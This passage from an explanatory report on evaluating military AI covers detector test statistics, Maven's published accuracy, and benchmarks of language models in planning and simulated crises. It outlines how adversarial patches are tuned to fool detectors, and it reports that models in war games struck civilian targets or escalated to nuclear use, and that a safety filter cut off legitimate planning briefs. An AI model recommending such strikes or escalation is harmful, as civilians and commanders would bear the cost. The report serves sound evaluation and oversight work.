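To test such a warning, an evaluator needs inputs that are unfamiliar in different ways. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) uses real and simulated radar images of ten types of vehicle. It adds images of two of those types from a steeper angle, which shortens their shadows, and 7,200 images of random noise. Noise is a reasonable first check, but an officer can recognize it without software. The steeper view is closer to a real mission, where a familiar vehicle may appear from a new angle.

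### How many tests a claim needs

A detector that makes no errors in a test may still have an appreciable error rate. If its true error rate is p, the chance that it makes no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate reasonably consistent with this result, testers set this chance to 5 per cent and solve for p, which gives about 3/n when p is small. A tester who sees no errors in n trials can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n.

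Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a failure rate is below 1 per cent takes 299 trials without a failure, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05 and 0.99²⁹⁸ is just over it. If one trial fails, the requirement rises to 473 trials. Showing a rate below 0.1 per cent takes 2,995 trials without a failure.

In the launcher test described earlier, the evaluator collected 100 launcher images from each terrain. Even if the detector had found all 100 in woodland, the evaluator could have claimed only that it misses fewer than about 3 per cent there. It found 99 of the 100 on farmland, which is consistent with a miss rate of nearly 5 per cent.

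A single demonstration is much weaker evidence of reliability than a laboratory test with many trials. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 demonstration at Fort Liberty, North Carolina, in which an AI program scanned satellite pictures and proposed a target. Soldiers confirmed that the target was a decommissioned tank, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. One success in one trial is consistent with a failure rate of up to 95 per cent.

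These calculations assume independent trials, but images are seldom independent. A drone filming at 30 frames a second collects 300 pictures of one parked launcher in ten seconds, but they all show the same vehicle in the same light, so they don't support the 1 per cent claim as 300 independent images would. Statisticians adjust for such overlap by dividing the number of images by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of images from each flight and r is the correlation between their results. For example, 300 images from ten flights, 30 from each, with a correlation of 0.5, are equivalent to roughly 19 independent images. If the test produces no failures, it shows only that the failure rate is below about 15 per cent. Testers can't estimate r from a test with no failures, so they have to get it from other data.

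The claim also covers only the conditions in the test. For the same assurance in each combination of four terrains, three kinds of weather, and day and night, a tester would need 24 sets of 299 images of launchers, or 7,176 images. Test sets for bad weather are much smaller, even for ordinary cars. One of them, Foggy Driving, has 101 real images, according to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026).

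Trial results describe only the version tested, so model updates are a further problem. If developers repeatedly retrain the detector and test it on the same images, they will tend to keep the changes that suit those images, and the score will rise faster than real performance. Performance can also decline while the model stays the same, for example when an enemy repaints its vehicles or the unit moves. The guidebook calls this drift and advises engineers to monitor for it by comparing recent inputs with the training and test data. To do this, they have to build in recording equipment that no single mission needs.

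### Published figures for Maven

Most of the public accuracy figures for military detectors concern Maven, and they come from journalists rather than test reports. Figures from before 2025 are useful only as a historical record, because the project has had years to replace or retrain the algorithms they describe.

The earliest results come from Maven's first combat trials at the end of 2017. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives an accuracy of about 80 per cent for people, vehicles and types of building after one week. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's history of the project, says that more than half of the early detections in Somalia were wrong. Both could be true, because "accuracy" can refer to either recall or precision. A detector that finds 80 of 100 vehicles and raises 100 false alarms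 has a recall of 80 per cent and a precision of 44 per cent.

The best-known comparison with people became public in 2024. According to *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time in tests, against 84 per cent for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. To judge this comparison fully, an evaluator would also need both false-alarm rates and the time each side took. Manson told The Wire China in 2026 that the Maven team had struggled to compare the system with people because it had no baseline for human performance. The team also argued that the comparison was unfair, since an algorithm can search far more territory than a person and pass what it finds to someone to check.

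The software can be faster than a human analyst. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of Manson's book, reports that an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before a drone strike, and that Maven later detected the man in the same video in under a second. But this was a single clip, and the analyst had been slow on it.

Moving models to new terrain lowers their scores by more than the gap between Maven and the analysts. *Point, click, destroy* reports that models with a 70 per cent success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people moved against green jungle instead of pale ground. In Ukraine in 2022, Manson told The Wire China, detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 per cent. The algorithms failed to recognise objects in snow and could not distinguish tanks that had lost their turrets, so they were no help in assessing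 damage. The team gathered satellite images of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv and had its suppliers retrain the algorithms, after which the scores began to recover.

Retraining is slow because a single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images, yet commanders would most want the tool in the opening days of a war. Retraining also left many errors. According to *Point, click, destroy*, Maven still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after it arrived in Ukraine, which would be 4,000 over an area 20 kilometres on each side.

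Maven's accuracy can also differ from one desert to another. Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’* reports that it can drop below 30 per cent in terrain like western Iraq, where the weather can change a landscape abruptly. An evaluator who had approved Maven for all deserts based on the Afghan figure could have greatly overestimated its accuracy there.

Official information from 2025 and 2026 contains little that an outsider could check. When The Cipher Brief asked Whitworth about progress in 2025, he cited an 80 per cent improvement in latency, the delay before results arrive, which measures speed, not accuracy. His agency has also begun to accredit detection models against formal criteria, with a standard model card for each, and had approved two when MeriTalk published *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*. Accreditation shows that a model met the criteria,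 but a commander would still need its scores for her own terrain.

The most recent account of performance at sea is mixed. In 2023 the Pentagon began collecting images of Chinese vessels on a large scale, and its staff have since shown the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that recognises a Chinese destroyer. Manson told The Wire China that accuracy was still lower than anyone would want. On a boat with only one camera, a drop of spray can interrupt tracking.

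### Why accuracy falls under new conditions

Outside researchers cannot run Maven, but they can experiment on open collections of synthetic aperture radar images. This type of radar builds a picture from many pulses sent by a moving aircraft or satellite. MSTAR, the best-known collection of military vehicle images, has ten classes, and modern networks classify close to 99 per cent of its images correctly.

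Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blacked out the middle of each MSTAR image to remove the vehicle. A modern network still classified 73.3 per cent of the images correctly, against 10 per cent for guessing. It must have been using the surroundings, perhaps because different vehicles stood on different patches of ground when the pictures were taken. On the newer ATRNet-STAR collection, which covers several scenes and has 40 classes, the network scored 63.3 per cent with the vehicle removed, against 2.5 per cent for guessing. In another comparison, it scored 30.8 per cent when given only the vehicle but 22.8 per cent when given the whole image, so the background was misleading it.

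A standard accuracy test would not expose this fault, because the test images share the training images' backgrounds. Shaya recommends publishing two extra scores with every accuracy figure, one for the background alone and one for the target alone. Both are easy to obtain once a labelled test set exists.

Shaya also varied the radar's downward viewing angle while keeping the amount of training data the same. Accuracy was 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent when it was 30 degrees away and 26 per cent when it was 45 degrees away. The likely cause, according to *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), is that even a small change of angle can alter which parts of a vehicle reflect most strongly, so the bright points that a network relies on move or vanish.

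Adding training images for some vehicle classes can reduce accuracy for the classes left out. At a gap of 45 degrees, Shaya's network scored 22.4 per cent when it had no training images of any class at the test angle. When most classes had such images and a few did not, accuracy for those few fell to 9.0 per cent. The network may have learned to associate that angle with the classes it had seen there. An army could easily create this situation, because it can photograph its own vehicles from every side but may have only a few pictures of an enemy's newest launcher.

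*ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which introduced the newer collection, found that two recent networks performed very well despite changes in the radar's frequency band and polarisation (the orientation of its waves). It found no method that handled changes of scene or large changes of angle well. A test team with a limited budget should therefore use more of its images to test changes of scene and angle than changes of frequency band and polarisation.

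Simulated images might fill the gaps, and computers can now make them quickly. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) describes a simulator that produces 21,600 radar images in under ten minutes on one graphics card. It also explains that models trained on simulations often do badly on real measurements because slow, faithful simulators cover only part of the range of real images, while fast, crude ones may produce images unlike any real ones. For ordinary photographs, *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) uses image-generating models prompted for vehicles in snow, dust storms and night-vision green. Generated images can add to the training data, but testing a detector on them would measure only its performance on generated images.

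Recent evidence on how weather affects detectors comes largely from civilian driving. Mahin and Das (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained several detectors only on clear daytime scenes and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The confidence scores of the YOLO family, which finds and labels objects in one pass, matched actual accuracy most closely. DETR, which uses the transformer design also found in language models, scored lowest on the study's index of robustness to weather. A buyer who compared detectors only on clear days would not see these differences. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* explores setting a separate alert threshold for each kind of weather as a partial remedy. A lower threshold in fog can recover some missed objects, but it also raises more false alarms that someone has to check.

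### Deliberate deception

An enemy can cause failures on purpose. Decoys are the oldest method, and Newswav lists them with snow and dense foliage among the things that hinder Maven. A newer method is the adversarial patch, a pattern designed to make a detector fail. The attacker places an arbitrary pattern on pictures of a vehicle and adjusts the pattern's colours step by step until the detector's score for the vehicle drops below the alert threshold. The attacker needs access to the detector or a similar one, or many chances to try patterns and see the results.

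The pattern may look like meaningless blotches or like something ordinary. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) cites a 2023 patch styled to look like rust, which a person might mistake for normal wear on an old vehicle.

Researchers usually begin with digital tests, in which software pastes an adversarial pattern into existing images. A physical attack is harder because the printer must reproduce the colours and the pattern must survive shadows, dirt, blur and changes in the drone's viewing angle. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals* deals with the limits that real inks impose on patterns seen from almost directly above, and *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) examines whether patches that work in software also work on real vehicles. A success rate from digital tests alone probably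 overstates the danger from a particular patch. However, one failed printed patch does not prove that a detector is safe, because the attacker can design another.

The 3/n rule does not hold against an enemy, because it assumes that the trials are a fair sample of the cases the detector will meet, and an enemy looks for cases in which the detector fails. A detector could pass 299 random trials and still miss every vehicle that carries a pattern designed to fool it. Testers therefore need a team that attacks the detector, and they should report how much access the team had, how much effort it put in, and how many of its attacks worked.

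### The person who receives the alert

All these tests end when the detector produces an output. Of the 585 alerts in the first example, one officer might reject nearly all of the 495 false ones while another approved the whole list, and the detector's precision would be 15 per cent in both cases. Kraus recounts how one officer described agreeing with Maven's algorithms in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." That could be appropriate reliance if the detections were right, or automation bias if many were wrong. We can't tell which from the detector's average accuracy, because it doesn't measure whether the officer caught the errors.

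A detector's recall makes no difference if people stop using it. The special operators who first received Maven's software in Somalia found it useless and disconnected it. Over time, with help from a Maven contractor, they found the models sometimes useful for detecting people and vehicles. To find out what a detector contributes, evaluators have to give its alerts, including some wrong ones, to people who do the job and compare each person's decisions with the ground truth.

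## Tests of language models that advise and plan

Testers can score an image detector because they know where the vehicles were. They have no known correct answer to score a plan against, and even the plan's outcome is weak evidence of its quality. Suppose a brigade has to cross a river, and a crossing would succeed 70 times in 100 in the north and 50 times in 100 in the south. If a language model recommends the north and the crossing fails, the recommendation was still the better one, because the north offered the higher chance of success.

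Success can also hide a model's mistakes. The model might have recommended the north because it misread a report and put the enemy's guns in the wrong place, but if the crossing succeeds, nobody has a reason to look for the error. One result also does little to separate good plans from mediocre ones. If an evaluator thought a plan was equally likely to have a 70 or a 50 per cent chance of success, seeing it succeed would shift the odds only to 7 to 5 in favour of the higher figure, and in a real war nobody knows those percentages.

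Evaluators therefore rely on substitutes. They check a plan against written rules, play it out in a simulation, give the model the same problem several times and compare the answers, or ask experts to score the plan.

### Expert scoring

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) uses expert scoring to test language models on mission analysis, the planning step in which a staff works out what problem it faces before proposing a course of action. Most of the team work for Scale AI, an American company that also sells planning software to the Pentagon. Planning experts invented ten crises, each with ten to twelve documents such as orders, intelligence summaries and legal annexes. Some reports are unconfirmed and some figures conflict, as they would in a real headquarters. The model reads the documents and writes a brief of up to 3,000 words.

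The experts also wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail items for grading the briefs. In one scenario, American forces protect civilians in Cuba, and one item requires the brief to explain how protecting them would weaken the regime. A brief by Claude Opus 5 failed this item because it listed the regime's vulnerabilities and called for releasing evidence about the killings, but didn't explain how protecting civilians would weaken the regime.

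Most items are requirements, weighted 9, 5 or 2. The rest are mistakes to avoid, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact, and a brief loses 5 or 9 points for each one it makes. The score is the weight of the requirements met minus the points lost for mistakes, all divided by the total weight of the requirements. For example, if a scenario had three requirements weighted 9, 5 and 2, a brief that met the first and last but made a 5-point mistake would score (11 − 5) / 16, or about 0.38.

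Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 did best of the twenty models, with 62 per cent of items right and a weighted score of 0.574. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.514, and GLM-5.3 scored 0.505, the highest of the open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. With only ten scenarios, each score is uncertain by about 0.08, so the test cannot show which of Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 is better. *WARBENCH* (2026), published seven months earlier, tested nine models on military decisions and found that closed models consistently outperformed open ones. The gap between closed and open models may have narrowed since, or the two benchmarks may score different things.

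In MA-Bench, the models met 58 per cent of the requirements when a single document stated the answer, 49 per cent when they had to combine several facts, and 33 per cent when they had to infer it. One requirement classed as inference closely repeats a sentence in the documents, so the categories are not always distinct. The models did worst at identifying what the commander still needed to know. About 60 per cent of the missed requirements were plain omissions and fewer than 2 per cent involved a wrong or unsupported statement, though the classification left 28 per cent unassigned. An officer reading the brief can check a false statement against the documents, but she may not notice an omission.

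False statements are a bigger problem when a model answers factual questions than when it writes briefs from supplied documents. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a general benchmark on which leading models invented answers to roughly 27 to 85 per cent of short factual questions. A good score for such briefs would therefore not justify using the same model to look up facts.

The safety filter on Claude Fable 5.1 cut off all five briefs for one MA-Bench scenario and four of the five for another, mid-sentence and without explanation. Excluding those nine briefs, the model scored about the same as Claude Opus 5, so its lower average came from the interrupted output. A commander would need to know about these interruptions before relying on the model in a crisis.

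Experts don't always agree on what a good brief contains. Four qualified planners independently graded the same 190 items and split two against two on 26 of them. Their agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Because experts' time is expensive, another language model, GPT-5.6, graded all the briefs. On the 164 items with a majority among the planners, it agreed with that majority 78 per cent of the time. Chance would have produced about 52 per cent agreement, given how often the model and the majority each failed an item, so the model's agreement with the majority on the same scale was (78 − 52) / (100 − 52), or 0.54.

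The model therefore grades about as reliably as another planner, which is a modest standard. The figure fell to 0.21 for the most serious mistakes, which a commander would most want to know about, so the benchmark measures those least reliably.

No planners wrote briefs of their own, so we can't tell whether 62 per cent is better or worse than a competent staff would score. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues say a planning team needs a week or more to write a brief, and they used the experts' time on the grading items instead. They also acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that a higher score means a better mission analysis. To find out, experts would have to read whole briefs alongside the documents and judge them as a commander would.

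### Rule checks and a simulated air war

When a test is based on rules, testers have something closer to an answer key. In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and Zhang (2026) tested 21 commercial models on 519 prompts they wrote based on the law of war, rules of engagement and the Pentagon's ethics regulation. They measured how often each model answered correctly and how often it refused, and reported critical gaps in the models' safety for military use.

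Such a test is quick to repeat whenever a new model appears. But a model that states a rule correctly may still recommend breaking it when the question is about something else. Refusals are also ambiguous, because a model should refuse an unlawful order but not a request to analyse a lawful operation. Obeying every rule does not ensure that a plan is good.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tests models' behavior rather than their knowledge of the rules. In each simulation, a single model controls six fictional countries in a 14-turn air conflict. Each turn, it chooses up to three actions per country from a menu of 30. The menu includes five strikes on military targets, five on civilian targets (including a hospital and a refugee camp), and five on dual-use targets, such as power stations, which serve both soldiers and civilians.

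The law of war requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilian ones, so Drinkall treats any strike on a target from the civilian list as crossing a red line. Strikes on dual-use targets fall in a grey zone because their legality depends on the circumstances. He ran each of three models 30 times, changing only the region, with ten runs each set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

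| Model | Runs with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run | Dual-use strikes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

LLaMA-3.1 was significantly more likely than GPT-4o or Gemini-2.5 to strike a civilian target at least once. The difference between GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5 could be due to chance, as could all the differences between the models in strikes on dual-use targets.

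To measure moral harm, Drinkall gave each civilian or dual-use strike an expected number of civilian casualties, averaged from three past attacks of the same kind. A strike on a bridge counts as 5 casualties and a strike on a residential city as 221. The average per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A test that asked each model for only one decision would not have shown this rise. Each value is based on only three attacks, so the numbers are better for comparing models than for estimating deaths.

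The experiment found little evidence of regional bias. The number of civilian strikes did not differ significantly between regions. The number of dual-use strikes differed in a few cases; Gemini-2.5, for example, made 82 per cent more of them in the Middle East than in the South China Sea. But with ten runs per model in each region, the experiment could easily have missed a small bias.

The menu also affects how to read the results. If every country used all three actions on every turn, a run would contain 252 actions, and picking at random would produce 42 civilian strikes. Even LLaMA-3.1 averaged fewer than four, so the models were mostly avoiding civilian targets, though a low rate does not make such strikes lawful. Half the menu consists of strikes, which Drinkall concedes may have encouraged aggression. Every target is also accurately labelled. A real planning tool might be more likely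 to recommend striking a hospital because it had misidentified the building, and the simulation leaves out that uncertainty. There were no human players for comparison, and all three models are now out of date.

### Escalation in simulated crises

Drinkall adapted his design from 2024 war games by Rivera and colleagues, in which language models ran invented countries. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) summarise the findings of that period in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. In Rivera's games, most models escalated, often suddenly and with no reliable pattern, and in rare cases an arms race ended in nuclear use. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a war game between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when the scenario changed. Shrivastava and colleagues found that rewording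 a crisis prompt, or running it again unchanged, changed the models' decisions.

Developers have since replaced those models, so their escalation rates don't describe current ones. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne put newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini, in charge of opposing states in a simulated nuclear crisis. He scored their moves on a scale that reaches 1,000 for strategic nuclear war. GPT-5.2's median score was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a deadline. Claude's was about 850 in both. Gemini's scores varied widely, and it was the only model to choose strategic nuclear war deliberately.

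In the policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that leading models show a pronounced escalation bias under time pressure. They suggest that a system may recommend escalation because it optimises for the tactical situation and gives too little weight to political consequences. Their warning fits GPT-5.2 in Payne's games much better than Claude, which escalated to nearly the same level with or without a deadline. Testers should run every crisis both with and without a time limit, because an open-ended test alone would have made GPT-5.2 look restrained.

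A simulated outcome also depends on the rules of the simulation. GPT-5.2 reached 1,000 twice, both times because the game included random accidents that could raise a player's move. The model had chosen 950 in one case and 725 in the other. A tester who recorded only how the games ended would have attributed to the model a decision it did not make. Its choice of 725 was still worrying, because that number stands for an expanded nuclear campaign.

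Results also depend on the opponent. According to Jensen and colleagues, threats in Payne's games were more likely to provoke further escalation than to make the other side yield. Models under pressure reduced their violence but never made concessions or withdrew, which human leaders have sometimes done. The same threat might work against a human opponent, or fail for different reasons.

### Consistency

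Testers can measure a model's consistency by repeating a question, which requires no experts, rules or simulated enemy. Suppose a tester gives a model the same brief 20 times, and it recommends option A 12 times, B 5 times and C 3 times. Of the 190 possible pairs of runs, 79 agree (66 on A, 10 on B and 3 on C), or about 42 per cent. An officer who asked twice would therefore probably get two different recommendations.

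The tester can then reword the brief and run it another 20 times. If the model now recommends A 4 times, B 11 times and C 5 times, 118 of the 400 possible pairs of an original run and a reworded run agree, or about 30 per cent. That is lower than the agreement within the first set (42 per cent) or the second (37 per cent), which suggests that the new wording changed the advice by more than the usual variation between runs. If she had run each version only once, she could not have separated the effect of the wording from that variation.

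A test that rewords an order must keep its meaning, which can be hard. In American military doctrine, "seize" and "secure" are different tasks, so a model that changes its plan when one word replaces the other might be responding correctly.

Jensen and colleagues measured consistency on a much larger scale. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. The team varied which country was deciding and sometimes added sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered each of the resulting 9,514 prompts five times, with the options randomly reordered each time.

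In the scenarios about escalation, a model chose among five options, from no escalation to the use of nuclear weapons. All five of a model's answers to the same prompt matched for 43 per cent of the prompts, ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Requiring five matching answers is stricter than measuring agreement between pairs. The model with the 12, 5 and 3 split would give five matching answers only about 8 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the prompts, a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others, which is a more serious inconsistency than switching between two conventional options.

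The choice of country had a larger effect than the added sentences. Averaged across the models, 31 per cent of answers threatened or used nuclear weapons when North Korea was deciding, compared with 10 per cent when the United States was. The added sentences changed the share by at most about 8 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues don't call the difference between countries a bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and some openly threaten early use.

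A model can be consistent and still be wrong. Gemini was the most consistent model in the escalation scenarios and also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers. A developer can make a model more consistent by lowering the setting that controls randomness, but the model will then repeat its mistakes too. Inconsistency can also be harmless if the model is switching between options that are about equally good.

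Inconsistency limits how accurate a model can be. If exactly one option is right, a model that splits 20 answers 12, 5 and 3 is right at most 60 per cent of the time and may be right only 15 per cent of the time. A model that always gives the same answer could be right every time or never.

Multiple-choice tests make consistency easy to measure, but they are unlike most planning. When Jensen and colleagues reran a sample of prompts with "None of the above" as an extra option, models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers and 14 of 24 arms-control answers. In those answers, they usually proposed a mixture of the listed options or attached conditions to one. Measuring consistency in free-form plans requires deciding whether two differently worded plans mean the same thing, and the experts' disagreements in MA-Bench suggest that this would be difficult.

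Neither MA-Bench nor Jensen's benchmark includes human answers, so the evidence that models can be more aggressive than experts still comes largely from the models of 2024. The two benchmarks also can't show how often two human planners would agree when given the same brief.

### Whether war can be predicted

Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, doubt that better models can solve the underlying problem. They compare war with the weather, which meteorologists can forecast reliably only about a week ahead, even with enormous numbers of measurements and a good understanding of the physics. An analyst predicting an uprising has at most a few hundred past cases, from different societies. Armed forces also hide their most valuable equipment, so commanders have the least data about the things they most need to know.

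Developers sometimes fill such gaps with simulated data. This can work for a missile, whose flight follows known physics. Nobody has an equally sound theory of how a population or an enemy general will behave, so the simulated cases may only reflect their designer's guesses. Probasco and colleagues cite research showing that few combat models that go beyond physics have been adequately validated.

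More data also wouldn't let anyone predict with certainty what an enemy will do next, just as nobody can know how a fair coin will land even after a million tosses.

As one remedy, the system could report that unrest followed in 90 per cent of past cases with the same warning signs, instead of "there is a 90 per cent chance of an uprising". The officer can then ask how many such cases there were and whether they resemble the current one.

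CSET's framework for commanders turns these concerns into questions under three headings. Scope covers what the system is for and whether anyone has tested it on that task. Data covers whether the training data supports the system's conclusions and whether enemy deception or uneven reporting has skewed it. Human-machine interaction covers how operators interpret the output, including the plausible reasons that language models tend to make up for their advice.

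The framework also recommends precautions. Commanders should set the times, places and conditions in which a unit may use a system, and change the permission as the risks change. Operators who work on lethal missions should pass an examination, and units should regularly renew their certification. Each unit should have an officer responsible for AI who reports errors and harm. These measures are sensible for a tool whose limits are known, but they cannot provide the missing evidence about whether its plans are good.

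Supporters of planning tools reasonably reply that a tool is useful if it helps staff plan better than they would without it, even if it can't predict a war. Human planners also face an unpredictable enemy with little data, and they are often tired and short of time. A model that produces a mediocre first draft in minutes could leave them hours to improve it.

The reply sets a fair standard, but someone has to show that a tool meets it. Probasco and colleagues note that when observations are scarce, intelligence analysts can draw on a richer understanding of the context than a model can. A quick draft could also make the final plan worse if the staff correct what is on the page and overlook what the model left out. To find out whether a tool meets the standard, an evaluator has to compare staffs that use it with staffs that don't.

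### The Defense Innovation Unit's evaluation harness

In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, asked companies for a system that could make such comparisons. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026) describes the project, MYSTIC DEPOT, which DIU launched with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. An evaluation harness is software that gives a model a set of tasks, records and scores its answers, and reports the results. Testers could use a common harness to run the same test on competing companies' models and repeat it when a new version appears. This would help the Pentagon, which wants to deploy new models within 30 days of their release.

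DIU asked for benchmarks as well as the software. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals*, suppliers had to explain how they would identify the abilities a mission requires, break them into measurable tasks and score them. They also had to set baselines with open models, which would show whether a new product improves on a freely available one. The benchmarks had to resist gaming, such as training a model on the test questions.

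The harness would also simulate poor communications and run automated attacks on the models. Peck, a Defense News correspondent, notes that DIU wanted no built-in advantage for any supplier or type of model.

The most useful requirement is a three-way comparison, in which experts would assess workload, usability and mission performance for people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. In an invented example, staffs alone meet 70 of 100 planning requirements and the model alone meets 60. If staffs using the model meet 80, the tool helps. If they meet 63, they may be accepting its draft too readily, and the armed force would get better plans without it. Testing only the model would not distinguish these cases, because its score would be 60 in both.

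The comparison is fair only if the staffs have equal time and similar experience. A staff that has already planned a scenario cannot approach it fresh, so evaluators would have to randomly assign several staffs to work with or without the tool. They would also still need a way to score the plans, and experts may disagree about what makes a plan good, which a test harness cannot resolve.

Companies had until 24 March to respond. By early October 2026, neither DIU nor the intelligence director's office appeared to have announced a contract or published results.

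## Analysis and simulation of human oversight designs

Before an armed force tries a system with real staff, analysts can use arithmetic or a simulation to estimate how many of the system's errors a proposed form of human oversight would stop. They have to assume how well people will check for errors, so the estimates are only as good as those assumptions. But these methods take little enough effort to use while designers can still change the system, and analysts can use them to find arrangements that would fail even with a diligent reviewer.

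### What policy and law require

The main American policy on human judgement in weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve every attack. It is more specific about the interface, which must be readily understandable to trained operators, show the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

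The directive offers limited protection for decision support because it covers only weapon systems. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes one that finds, cues or ranks targets, provided that an operator decides which to engage. Whether the directive covers the launcher tool in the earlier example therefore depends on where the tool runs. The directive applies if engineers build the tool into a rocket battery's fire controls, but probably doesn't if the tool runs on a headquarters computer and the officer radios her decision to the battery, although the same error could lead to the same strike.

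Under the directive's strictest check, a senior review, three top officials must approve a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. At the second approval, they verify that the programme has shown its interface and training allow appropriate human judgement. Semi-autonomous weapons must still undergo realistic testing but are exempt from this review, so the three officials don't have to confirm that the operator's choice is more than a formality.

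Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 2026, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it annually, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described the 2023 wording as current policy. The deadline passed in early September, and by late October no new version appeared to be public.

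Outside the Pentagon, much of the debate concerns "meaningful human control". According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced the term in a 2013 report on British weapons, and by 2014 it was central to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. The term has no agreed definition and is not part of international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. The United States has criticised it as subjective and ambiguous.

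The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for such control, based on a theory of moral responsibility. The process that leads to an action must respond to reasons for and against it, and the person must own that process. A tool that recommends striking a house whether or not a family has moved in would fail the first condition. The second would fail if an officer approved the strike but considered the software responsible. Liu and Xu also cite a more practical definition, by Boardman and Butcher, under which people must be able to make informed choices in time to influence the system. An evaluator can therefore check whether the person has enough information, time and authority.

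According to *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), people must make the legal determinations, such as whether the expected civilian harm from an attack would be excessive compared with its military advantage. They may use decision-support software to inform that judgement. But the law requires them to assess information from all available sources, so relying on one system's output alone is unlikely to be enough.

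The ICRC is particularly concerned about software that merges several analyses into one output. If people used to take part in each step, an officer may be left only to accept or reject the result. The ICRC recommends designs that let users check an output against another source and give them time to deliberate. Armies already recognise slowing down as a way to reduce civilian casualties.

### Five forms of oversight

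Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, classify arrangements of people and AI by whose action is necessary and when the person can act. Here are five of them, with what the person would need in each:

| Design | The person's role | Information | Time | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human approver | Accepts or rejects one proposal | The evidence behind it | Enough to check every proposal | To reject it |
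| Human selector | Chooses among several proposals | The evidence for each and how they differ | Enough to compare them | To reject them all |
| Command by veto | May stop an action before it is final | Prompt notice and the evidence | Enough before the deadline | To stop the action alone |
| Human supervisor | Watches the system and intervenes | Its current behaviour and signs of failure | Continuous attention | To take over or switch it off |
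| Executive command | Sets general guidance, such as how cautious to be | How the guidance changes the system's behaviour | Mostly beforehand | To set limits that bind the system |

Requiring an officer to approve recommendations and giving her a veto over them lead to different results when she runs out of time. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations an hour, 5 per cent of them wrong, and the officer can check 60. The other 40 wait if she has to approve each one, but go ahead if she has only a veto, including about two that are wrong. A test of a veto should therefore count the actions that proceed before anyone looks at them.

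A selector has more choice than an approver, but the software still determines the options. If all three proposed strikes depend on the same misidentified building, choosing among them won't correct the error. Executive command takes little time per action, but a commander who selects "cautious" needs to know how many more launchers the system will miss as a result.

The Pentagon may be moving towards veto or supervision. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, it approved an unpublished revision of its targeting doctrine in April 2026. The revised doctrine envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas in current systems a human initiates actions. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, because the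 doctrine describes a possible future.

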